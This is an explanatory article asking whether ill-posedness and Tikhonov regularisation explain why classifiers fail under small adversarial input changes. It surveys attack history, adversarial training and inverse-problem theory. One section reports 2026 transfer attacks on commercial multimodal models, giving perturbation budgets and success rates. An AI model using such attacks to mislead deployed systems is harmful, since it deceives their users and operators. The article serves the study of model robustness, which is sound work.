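# Does Tikhonov regularisation theory explain why classifiers fail under small input changes?

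## Small input changes that flip a classifier, and the ill-posedness explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "lorry", or files into "harmless" or "malicious". Engineers train most classifiers by adjusting the many numbers in a flexible function until it gives the right category on a large set of labelled examples. A trained classifier can be very accurate on new inputs, yet someone can make it return a wrong category by altering a correctly classified photograph very slightly, in a pattern chosen for the purpose, even though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Such an alteration is usually called an adversarial perturbation.

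One proposed explanation comes from the mathematics of working backwards from measurements to the thing measured, as when a hospital scanner reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray readings. Many such problems are ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in the readings can cause a huge error in the reconstruction. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed a general remedy called regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit to the measurements in exchange for a solution that is small or smooth. Classifiers resemble ill-posed problems in that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. If learning from examples is itself ill-posed, Tikhonov's theory might explain this weakness and show how to fix it.

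### Scores, boundaries and training

A classifier takes an input $x$ that is a list of $d$ numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has $d = 28 \times 28 = 784$. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d = 196{,}608$. In the usual construction, described in *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (Oberman, 2019), a score function $f$ computes one real number for each of $K$ categories, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the classifier predicts the category with the largest number. With two categories, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the label.

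The scores of a neural network vary continuously with the input. The label cannot: it stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. The inputs at which it jumps form the decision boundary, and the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of that boundary is the margin of $x$. For two categories, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, write it as the length of the smallest change $h$ that flips the sign of the score:

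$$\Delta(x) = \min_h \{\, \|h\|_2 : f(x)\,f(x+h) \le 0 \,\}.$$

They then average this over the data distribution to get one figure for the whole classifier, its class stability. This figure does not depend on the true labels, so a useless classifier can still be stable. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, so no change to an input can flip its label.

Training means choosing the adjustable numbers, or weights, $w$. The natural target would be the share of wrong answers on the $n$ training examples, but that share jumps as the weights change and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise the average of a smoother stand-in, the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the scores favour the wrong category:

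$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big).$$

This formula includes only the scores at the training inputs $x_i$, not the scores at $x_i + h$, however small $h$ is.

### How small is small

An adversarial perturbation is a change $h$ to the input, of size at most $\varepsilon$, chosen to make the classifier err. Two common measures of size are the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single input value.

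The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms can rank the same two input changes in opposite orders. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. Raising them all by one step makes a change nobody would notice, with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1/255 and an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.52$. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 instead gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ size but a smaller $\ell_2$ size than that of the unnoticeable change. In general, a change $h$ to an image with $d$ values satisfies $\|h\|_\infty \le \|h\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|h\|_\infty$. For this image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a limit on the size of a change means very little unless it specifies the norm.

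For images, most of the literature uses $\ell_\infty$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this by noting that the file format discards differences smaller than one step, so a classifier has no reason to treat two images differently when no pixel value differs by that much. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which is the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network rescales pixel values.

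### The safe radius around an input

How far can an input move before its label is at risk? A partial answer comes from the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the score function, the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Let $g(x)$ be the score gap, the difference between the highest score at $x$ and the runner-up. (Many authors call this gap the margin too, which invites confusion, because the gap is in units of score and the margin in units of input.) Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, show that no change $h$ with

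$$\|h\|_2 < \frac{g(x)}{2L}$$

can alter the label. The proof is short. Such an $h$ moves every score by less than $g(x)/2$. The top score falls by less than half the gap, each rival rises by less than half the gap, and so no rival catches up. With a gap of 2 and $L = 10$, the input is safe within a radius of 0.1. With a single score and two categories the same reasoning gives $|f(x)|/L$.

The Lipschitz constant means little without the gap. Multiply every score by 100 and $L$ grows a hundredfold, but so does the gap, and every label and every margin stays where it was. A small $L$ is no comfort either if the gap is tiny. Fawzi and colleagues have a neat example of this. Their images are squares of $d$ pixels that contain one line, vertical in the first category and horizontal in the second. Vertical images also get a small amount $a$ of extra brightness in every pixel, and horizontal images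 lose the same amount. The score

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i \;-\; 1$$

comes out at $+\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every vertical image and $-\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every horizontal one, so this classifier makes no mistakes. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and the margin of every image is $\sqrt{d}\,a$. For a 100 by 100 image with $a = 0.001$ that is 0.1, which an attacker can cover by shifting each pixel by a quarter of one 8-bit step. The score tracks total brightness, while a person looks at the direction of the line. Perfect accuracy and a negligible margin are quite compatible.

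### Discovery, 2013 to 2014

Security researchers had studied evasion for some time, because spammers and malware writers look for inputs that get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended this work beyond simple classifiers. The attack started from a malicious sample and used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. It easily evaded both neural networks and support vector machines trained to detect malicious PDF files.

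Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew wide attention in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in a chosen wrong category, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They made the image classifier AlexNet label various photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps of an 8-bit pixel value. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero on the network they were made for. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Fawzi and colleagues later proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which tolerate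 more random noise than adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

The weakness was not specific to one training run either. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations made for the first network, scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, made the second misclassify 43% of test digits, while random noise of that size caused errors on under 3%.

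The same paper includes a short analysis of "unstability", based on the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a layered network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for any input. They note that a large bound does not show that adversarial perturbations exist, although a small one would rule them out. Ehrhardt and colleagues add that products of this sort tend to be pessimistic. Szegedy and colleagues end the analysis by proposing to penalise the layer bounds during training, which is already a form of regularisation.

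A year later Goodfellow and colleagues listed the speculative explanations then in circulation, including "insufficient regularization", and argued that none was necessary. If each input to a linear score $w \cdot x$ moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This sum grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For the 224 by 224 image above, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, a change of one 8-bit step in every input moves the score by about 5.9. On this account, high dimension and near-linear behaviour are enough to explain the failures without ill-posedness.

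### Adversarial training

The most direct countermeasure is to put the perturbations into the training formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that became standard. On a finite training set it reads

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|h\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + h; w),\, y_i\big).$$

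The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change within the budget around each training input, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low under those changes. If the inner maximum is small enough at a training input, no permitted change can flip that input's label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by changing the input in repeated small steps that raise the loss, moving it back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

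### The weakness in current models

The problem persists after more than a decade of larger models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports August 2026 tests on five commercial models that take images and answer in text: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each model, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of images. Without access to the model's internals, they altered the first image in each pair by at most 16/255 in $\ell_\infty$ to make the model describe it as if it were the second. A separate language model compared the two descriptions, and an attack counted as a success if they were similar enough. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, ranging from 55.7% on one GPT-5.6 version to 81.2% on Gemini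 3.7 Flash.

That figure is a lower bound, because a better attack could succeed more often. The best earlier method managed 45.2% on the same models. But the attack's budget of sixteen steps per colour value is much larger than the single step of 2014, and success falls steeply at smaller budgets. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, varied the budget against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

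| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

These attackers can only guess at how the model works, and they aim for a particular wrong answer. Attackers who can compute the model's gradients do much better. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Undefended, CLIP had 0.00% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and averaged 2.69% over fifteen datasets. Many multimodal models use CLIP or a similar model to read images, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) traces their weakness to that component, which adversarial training can make more robust.

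### The explanation as four premises

The ill-posedness explanation has circulated mostly in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Learning a classifier from examples is an ill-posed problem.
2. Solutions of ill-posed problems are unstable: a small error in the data can change the solution a great deal.
3. The sensitivity of a trained classifier to adversarial perturbations is that same instability.
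4. So a regulariser that restores stability will remove the sensitivity.

Premise 1 uses "ill-posed" in the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's technical sense: a problem is ill-posed if a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may not depend continuously on the data. The argument that learning is ill-posed starts from the fact that a finite set of examples leaves the function undetermined everywhere else. Oberman argues that deep networks can express so many functions that their fixed list of weights hardly restricts which function is learned, so training needs an added penalty, $\lambda R(f)$, of the kind used for inverse problems. Tikhonov's choice, in Oberman's notation, is $R(f) = \int |\nabla f(x)|^2\,dx$, which is large when the score function is steep.

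Premise 2 comes from the theory of inverse problems, where the data are measurements and the solution is the object being measured. In learning, the data are the training examples and the solution is the whole function $f$. Premise 3 then links the sensitivity of $f$ to changes in the training data with a different property, the sensitivity of a fixed, trained $f$ to changes in its input $x$. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018), which deals with networks that predict numbers instead of categories, makes this link explicitly. It attributes adversarial examples to the numerical instability of the solution that training reaches. Ehrhardt and colleagues draw a weaker connection, treating the reconstruction of an object from noisy measurements and the classification of a perturbed image as two uses for a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant.

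Premise 4 is the part of the explanation that experiments can test. Because of this premise, the 2018 paper adds a stability penalty to the training loss, much as Szegedy and colleagues had proposed penalising layer bounds. Oberman starts from adversarial training instead and shows that, to a first approximation, it amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under one scaling of the perturbation, that penalty has Tikhonov's squared form. If the premise holds, a penalty of suitable weight should widen a classifier's margins until no allowed perturbation reaches the boundary, with a tolerable loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

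## Ill-posed problems and what Tikhonov regularisation guarantees

The first two premises of the ill-posedness explanation rest on the theory of inverse problems, in which an unknown object $x$ produces data $y = Ax$ and the known forward operator $A$ describes the measurement. For the hospital scanner, $x$ is the density of a slice of the body, and $A$ adds up that density along the path of each X-ray. The theory's guarantees for such problems hold only under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook when the term "regularisation" is used in another field.

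### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 Hadamard set out what a reasonable problem should satisfy. For the equation $Ax = y$ the conditions are:

1. **Existence:** for every $y$ there is an $x$ with $Ax = y$.
2. **Uniqueness:** there is only one such $x$.
3. **Stability:** $x$ depends continuously on $y$, so that if the data converge to $y$, the solutions converge to $x$.

A problem that meets all three is well-posed.

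Existence fails when measurement errors produce readings that no object could have caused. Uniqueness fails when the measurement loses information. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives the example of converting a grey-scale image to black and white, after which the original greys can't be recovered. For linear problems, the routine fix for both failures is to choose an $x$ that minimises the misfit $\|Ax - y\|$ and, if several do, the one with the smallest norm. The pseudo-inverse, written $A^\dagger$, maps the data to this solution, and $x^\dagger = A^\dagger y$ is the solution it gives from exact data.

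Instability is harder to repair. The standard small example is differentiation, where the data are a function and the unknown is its slope. In *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Clason (2020) adds a ripple $\delta \sin(kt/\delta)$ to the data. The ripple is never higher than $\delta$, but its slope, $k\cos(kt/\delta)$, reaches $k$ however small $\delta$ is. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $k = 100$, an error of 0.001 in the data becomes an error of 100 in the slope.

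Whether differentiation is stable depends on the norm. If the size of a data error includes the size of its slope, the ripple is no longer a small error, and differentiation becomes stable. But that norm is only appropriate if someone has already measured the slope, which is what differentiation is meant to find.

Computers work with finite lists of numbers, and every linear map between finite lists is continuous, so strictly speaking the instability disappears. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) describes what remains as ill-conditioning, meaning amplification that is finite but very large. On a grid of $N$ points across the unit interval, the slope is the difference between neighbouring readings times $N - 1$. If two neighbours are off by $\delta$ in opposite directions, the slope is off by $2(N-1)\delta$, which is 2,000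 times the error in the data for 1,001 points and grows as the grid gets finer.

### How inversion amplifies noise

For a large class of operators there is an exact account of which errors grow and by how much. The class is that of compact operators, which are those that smooth their input so strongly that operators with finitely many degrees of freedom can approximate them as closely as one likes. Integration, heat flow and many kinds of blurring belong to it. A compact linear operator has a singular value expansion,

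$$Ax = \sum_n \sigma_n \langle x, v_n\rangle\, u_n .$$

Here the $v_n$ are patterns in the object, the $u_n$ are patterns in the data, and each family is orthonormal (its members have length 1 and are at right angles to one another). The operator multiplies the amount of $v_n$ in $x$ by the singular value $\sigma_n > 0$ and outputs that amount of $u_n$. If there are infinitely many singular values, they shrink towards zero, so the measurement almost erases the later patterns, which are usually the fine detail.

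Inversion has to undo each multiplication:

$$A^\dagger y = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n} \langle y, u_n\rangle\, v_n .$$

Suppose the noise is $\delta u_n$, an error of size $\delta$ along a single data pattern. The solution then changes by $\delta/\sigma_n$. Because $\sigma_n$ tends to zero, this change can be arbitrarily large, however small $\delta$ is, so the pseudo-inverse is discontinuous. Exact data cause no trouble because their components shrink fast enough to offset the division by $\sigma_n$, but the components of noise usually don't.

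The faster the singular values fall, the more severely ill-posed the problem is. For integration on the unit interval, whose inverse is differentiation, Clason computes $\sigma_n = 2/((2n-1)\pi)$, so inversion multiplies an error in the hundredth pattern by about 313. A much worse case, from Melnyk and Neumayer's lecture notes, is recovering the initial temperature of a rod from its temperature at a later time $T$. For a rod of length 1 with its ends held at zero and a thermal diffusivity of 1, the singular values are $e^{-(n\pi)^2 T}$. At $T = 0.1$, inversion multiplies an error in the first pattern by 2.7, in the third by about 7,200 and in the fifth by about $5 \times 10^{10}$. Clason calls differentiation moderately ill-posed and problems like the rod exponentially ill-posed, and expects at best a very rough approximation for the latter.

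### Tikhonov's filter

Tikhonov regularisation replaces exact inversion with a compromise. Given noisy data $y^\delta$, it selects the $x$ that minimises

$$\|Ax - y^\delta\|^2 + \alpha \|x\|^2, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

The patterns are orthonormal, so this splits into a separate problem for each $n$. Write $x_n$ for the amount of $v_n$ in the solution and $y_n$ for the amount of $u_n$ in the data. The task is to minimise $(\sigma_n x_n - y_n)^2 + \alpha x_n^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma_n(\sigma_n x_n - y_n) + \alpha x_n = 0$, and therefore

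$$x_n = \frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_n^2 + \alpha}\; y_n .$$

Tikhonov regularisation replaces the factor $1/\sigma$ with the filter $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$. For patterns that the measurement preserves well, with $\sigma^2$ much larger than $\alpha$, the two are nearly equal. For patterns that the measurement almost erases, the filter is close to $\sigma/\alpha$, which goes to zero as $\sigma$ does, while $1/\sigma$ grows without bound.

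The largest possible amplification follows from a line of calculus. The derivative of the filter with respect to $\sigma$ is $(\alpha - \sigma^2)/(\sigma^2+\alpha)^2$, which is zero at $\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha}$, where the filter equals

$$\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{\alpha + \alpha} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt\alpha} .$$

So the map $R_\alpha$ from data to Tikhonov solution has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, no error in the data can grow more than fivefold, whatever the operator. (Clason uses the rounder bound $1/\sqrt\alpha$, which leads to the same conclusions.) Computing the solution doesn't require the singular values, because it solves the well-posed linear equation $(A^*A + \alpha I)x = A^*y^\delta$, where $A^*$ is the adjoint of $A$ (for a real matrix, its transpose).

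The price is a bias. Even from exact data, the method recovers only a fraction $\sigma_n^2/(\sigma_n^2+\alpha)$ of each pattern.

### A two-number example

The operator $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second tenfold. If the true object is $x = (1, 0.2)$, the exact data are $(1, 0.02)$. Noise of $(0, 0.1)$ changes them to $(1, 0.12)$.

Direct inversion multiplies the second reading by 10 and returns $(1, 1.2)$, with an error of 1.0. Tikhonov regularisation with $\alpha = 0.01$ multiplies the first reading by $1/1.01$ and the second by $0.1/(0.01+0.01) = 5$. It returns about $(0.99, 0.60)$, with an error of about 0.40.

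Part of that improvement is luck. The filter cuts the effect of the noise on the second number from 1.0 to 0.5, and its bias lowers the answer by 0.1, which happens to offset part of the remaining error. With noise of $(0, -0.1)$, which is just as large, the two errors add up instead.

| $\alpha$ | Error, noise $(0, 0.1)$ | Error, noise $(0, -0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct inversion) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
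| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

A small $\alpha$ leaves noise in the solution, and a large one suppresses the object along with the noise. A good solution therefore depends on choosing $\alpha$ well, and most of the theory is about how to do that.

### What "convergent" means

For any $\alpha$ the total error is at most the sum of a noise part and a bias part:

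$$\|R_\alpha y^\delta - x^\dagger\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt\alpha} \;+\; \|R_\alpha y - x^\dagger\| .$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, the bound on the noise part grows without limit while the bias part goes to zero. A sensible method therefore lowers $\alpha$ as the measurements improve, but not too fast. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, give the usual definition. A convergent regularisation is a family of continuous maps $R_\alpha$ together with a rule for choosing $\alpha$, such that for every exact $y$ on which the pseudo-inverse is defined,

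$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\; \sup\big\{ \|R_{\alpha(\delta, y^\delta)}\, y^\delta - x^\dagger\| : \|y^\delta - y\| \le \delta \big\} = 0 .$$

The supremum is over all noise of size at most $\delta$, including the most damaging. This worst-case form resembles the inner maximum in adversarial training, where $\delta$ corresponds to the budget $\varepsilon$. Burger and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a simple reconstruction operator is a convergent regularisation.

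Tikhonov's method converges as $\delta \to 0$ if $\alpha \to 0$ and $\delta/\sqrt\alpha \to 0$. The rule $\alpha = \delta$ meets both conditions, and the noise part of the error is then at most $\sqrt\delta/2$. The rule $\alpha = \delta^2$ fails the second condition. Its bound on the noise part stays at one half however accurate the measurements become, and some noise produces an error that large.

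This guarantee only covers the limit as the noise goes to zero. Without further assumptions, there is no bound on the error at the noise level of an actual instrument.

### Why no single rate covers every solution

For any noise level $\delta$, the list of patterns eventually reaches one with $\sigma_n \le \delta$. The objects $v_n$ and $-v_n$ both have norm 1, and their exact data, $\sigma_n u_n$ and $-\sigma_n u_n$, are each within $\delta$ of zero. If the instrument reads zero, either object could be the true one. Any method returns a single answer for that reading, and since the objects are a distance 2 apart, the answer is at least 1 away from one of them.

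This works for every $\delta$, with a pattern further down the list for smaller $\delta$. So although the error for each fixed object goes to zero as $\delta$ does, at every noise level the method gets some objects of norm 1 completely wrong. Clason proves more generally that if one error bound that shrinks with $\delta$ held for all exact data of norm at most 1, the pseudo-inverse would be continuous and the problem would not have needed regularising.

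To get a rate, one has to rule out objects like $v_n$ for large $n$. A source condition does this. A common version assumes that

$$x^\dagger = A^*A\,w \quad \text{with} \quad \|w\| \le \rho,$$

which means that the amount of $v_n$ in the object is $\sigma_n^2$ times the amount in some $w$ of limited size. In other words, the object contains little of what the measurement almost erases. This is a smoothness assumption in disguise. When $A$ is integration on the unit interval, the condition implies that the object has a second derivative of norm at most $\rho$.

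The rate now takes only a few lines. The bias in pattern $n$ is $\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n^2+\alpha}\,\sigma_n^2 w_n$, which is never larger than $\alpha |w_n|$, so the whole bias is at most $\alpha\rho$ and

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt\alpha} + \alpha\rho .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\alpha = (\delta/4\rho)^{2/3}$, where it equals about $1.19\,\rho^{1/3}\delta^{2/3}$. The error shrinks like $\delta^{2/3}$, which is slower than the noise, so measurements a thousand times more precise reduce the error by a factor of 100.

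No method can do much better than Tikhonov's on this class of objects. The two objects $\pm\rho\sigma_n^2 v_n$ satisfy the source condition and produce data of size $\rho\sigma_n^3$. When $\delta$ equals that size, a reading of zero is consistent with both, so every method has an error of at least $\rho\sigma_n^2 = \rho^{1/3}\delta^{2/3}$ on one of them. At those noise levels, the worst-case error of Tikhonov's method is at most 20% above the smallest that any method can achieve.

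Clason shows that Tikhonov's method with a parameter rule based on $\delta$ alone cannot converge faster than $\delta^{2/3}$, except in the trivial case $x^\dagger = 0$, even if the object is much smoother than the source condition requires. Some other methods don't have this limit, including Landweber iteration, which is gradient descent on the misfit, stopped early. Its number of steps corresponds to $1/\alpha$.

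A source condition is an assumption about the object that the data cannot confirm, because noise hides the patterns that the condition restricts. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (Abhishake, Helin and Mücke, 2023) describes the same situation in statistical learning, where convergence to the target function can be extremely slow as the sample grows unless prior assumptions restrict which distributions could have produced the data.

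### Why the guarantee needs the noise level

Rules for choosing $\alpha$ fall into three types. An a priori rule, such as $\alpha = \delta$ above, uses only $\delta$. An a posteriori rule uses $\delta$ and the data. A heuristic rule uses the data alone.

The best-known a posteriori rule is Morozov's discrepancy principle. The true object's exact data can differ from the noisy data by up to $\delta$, so there is no point in fitting the noisy data more closely than that. The rule takes the largest $\alpha$ for which the misfit $\|AR_\alpha y^\delta - y^\delta\|$ is at most $\tau\delta$, where $\tau$ is a constant slightly above 1. In the two-number example, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1.1$, this gives $\alpha \approx 0.05$ and an error of about 0.05 for the noise $(0, 0.1)$. For the opposite noise it gives $\alpha \approx 0.09$ and an error of about 0.29. The principle does not require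 $\rho$, which is usually unknown, but its guaranteed rate with Tikhonov's method is at best $\delta^{1/2}$.

Heuristic rules would be more convenient still, since many instruments come without a reliable noise level. In 1985 the Soviet mathematician Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can give a convergent regularisation of an unstable problem. The result is now known as the Bakushinskii veto, and its proof is short:

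1. If the rule ignores $\delta$, the whole method is one fixed map $R$ from data to solutions.
2. Exact data are admissible at every noise level, however small. Convergence therefore forces $R$ to return the exact solution, $R(y) = A^\dagger y$, whenever the data are exact.
3. Now take exact data $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from different objects, converging to $y$. Each $y_k$ also counts as a noisy reading of $y$, with noise level $\|y_k - y\|$, so convergence forces $R(y_k)$ to approach $A^\dagger y$.
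4. But $R(y_k) = A^\dagger y_k$ by step 2. So $A^\dagger y_k$ approaches $A^\dagger y$ for every such sequence, which makes the pseudo-inverse continuous and the problem stable after all.

Differentiating a recorded curve is one example. If the recording has a fine ripple, it might be a noisy recording of a smooth curve or an exact recording of a rippled one. Those two curves have very different slopes, and we can't tell which slopes are correct without knowing the noise level $\delta$.

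Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, apply the veto to machine learning. Engineers who train a network to solve an inverse problem often add a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ on the weights and call it regularisation. They usually pick $\lambda$ by trial and error, without reference to the noise level $\delta$, so the trained network is a fixed continuous map that does not depend on $\delta$. The veto implies that such a map cannot be a regularising algorithm for an unstable problem. Adding a penalty of the same form as Tikhonov's is therefore not enough to obtain his guarantee. Leonov and Lukyanenko conclude that standard networks can solve only problems that are conditionally well-posed in Tikhonov's sense, meaning that the inverse is continuous once the solutions are restricted to a suitable set, typically a compact one. The argument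 concerns a worst-case guarantee as $\delta \to 0$, so it does not show that a network trained for one particular noise level will do badly at that level. The article does not discuss classification.

### Rules that work without the noise level

Despite the veto, people use heuristic rules all the time, often with good results. This is possible because step 3 of the proof assumes noisy data that exactly match the clean data from some other object, which seldom happens in practice. Operators such as blurring produce very smooth data, whereas random noise is rough.

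The Hanke–Raus rule, for example, picks the $\alpha$ that minimises the misfit divided by $\sqrt\alpha$. It fails in the two-number example because every pair of readings is exact data for some object. The misfit therefore falls to zero in proportion to $\alpha$, the ratio also falls to zero, and the rule drives $\alpha$ towards zero and the error towards 1.0. The rule does better with a third sensor that would read zero for every object if there were no noise, and so in effect measures the noise. If this sensor reads 0.1, no choice of $x$ can fit that reading, so the misfit never drops below 0.1 and the ratio grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The minimum is then at $\alpha \approx 0.23$, and the error is about 0.24.

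Clason proves a general version of this. The Hanke–Raus rule converges if a source condition holds and at least a fixed share of the noise lies outside anything the operator can produce or approximate. *Hanke-Raus heuristic rule for variational regularization in Banach spaces* (2016) extends such results to nonlinear problems, *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) to noise so rough that its ordinary norm may be infinite, and *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (2019) to penalties other than the squared norm. All three rely on conditions that restrict the noise. For random noise, *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) mentions an alternative, which is to repeat the measurement and estimate the noise level from the spread of the results.

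These results are consistent with the veto because they assume something about the type of noise instead of requiring its size to be known. That assumption is reasonable for an instrument with random errors. It would be much less safe against an opponent who chooses the error on purpose, because the opponent could choose noise that looks like clean data.

*A noise-level-free parameter-choice rule for iterated Lavrentiev regularization* (2026) tests a heuristic rule for an iterative relative of Tikhonov's method. When the stated $\delta$ was lower than the real error, the rules based on $\delta$ ran for too many steps, while the heuristic rule adapted and in some tests matched the best choice in hindsight. With a reliable $\delta$, a suitable $\tau$ and an exact model, the discrepancy principle could do as well or better. But the results of the rule based on $\delta$ depended heavily on $\tau$.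 A value of 12 worked well overall, while 1.9 led to too many steps at very low noise, and nobody can know a good value in advance.

### What the theory needs

All of these guarantees depend on four ingredients:

- **A known operator $A$.** If $A$ itself contains errors, the theory needs a bound on those too. Leonov and Lukyanenko give the pseudo-inverse of a singular matrix as an example of an ill-posed problem in finite dimensions. Changing the zero in $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ to 0.001 changes an entry of the pseudo-inverse from 0 to 1,000.
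- **A true solution $x^\dagger$.** Convergence means convergence to something, and here it is the smallest object that fits the exact data. Any part of the real object that $A$ erases completely stays lost, even with perfect measurements.
- **A noise level $\delta$,** or an assumption about the noise that can stand in for it. In the statistical setting of Abhishake and colleagues, each reading has a random error and the error bounds depend on the number of readings.
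- **A norm** for the data and another for the solutions. The same problem can be stable in one pair of norms and unstable in another, as differentiation is.

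## Stability to the training set and stability to the input

Premise 3 of the ill-posedness explanation conflates instability of the learned function when the training set changes with instability of its score when the input changes.

A learning method can be stable to changes in its training set without being stable to changes in its input, and vice versa, as two artificial examples show. The first method ignores its training set and always returns the brightness score of Fawzi and colleagues, whose margins are so small that a negligible change to an input can reverse its prediction. The second gives every input the label of the first training example, so replacing that example can reverse all of its predictions, but changing an input has no effect. Any link between the two kinds of stability must therefore come from something specific about how real methods learn.

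### Learning as an inverse problem

The method for which the link is easiest to study is regularised least squares, which chooses the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|_H^2 .$$

Here $H$ is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a space of functions with an inner product, in which the value $f(x)$ at any point depends continuously on $f$. Every such space has a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity between inputs, that satisfies

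$$f(x) = \langle f, k(x,\cdot)\rangle_H .$$

This equation, called the reproducing property, means that the value of $f$ at $x$ is the inner product of $f$ with the function $k(x,\cdot)$. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel of width $s$, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$. The functions in its space are weighted sums of smooth bumps of width $s$, and limits of such sums. The minimiser is a weighted sum of $n$ bumps, one centred on each training input.

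The formula looks just like Tikhonov's, and people had noticed the resemblance long before anyone made it exact. *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2005) did so by defining the forward operator, the exact data and what counts as noise.

| Inverse problem | Regularised least squares |
|---|---|
| Unknown object | A function $f$ in $H$ |
| Forward operator $A$ | The inclusion of $H$ in a larger space, where the size of a function is its root-mean-square value over the input distribution |
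| Exact data | The regression function $m(x)$, the average label at $x$ |
| Noisy data | The $n$ training labels |
| Noisy operator | Sampling: $f \mapsto (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$ |
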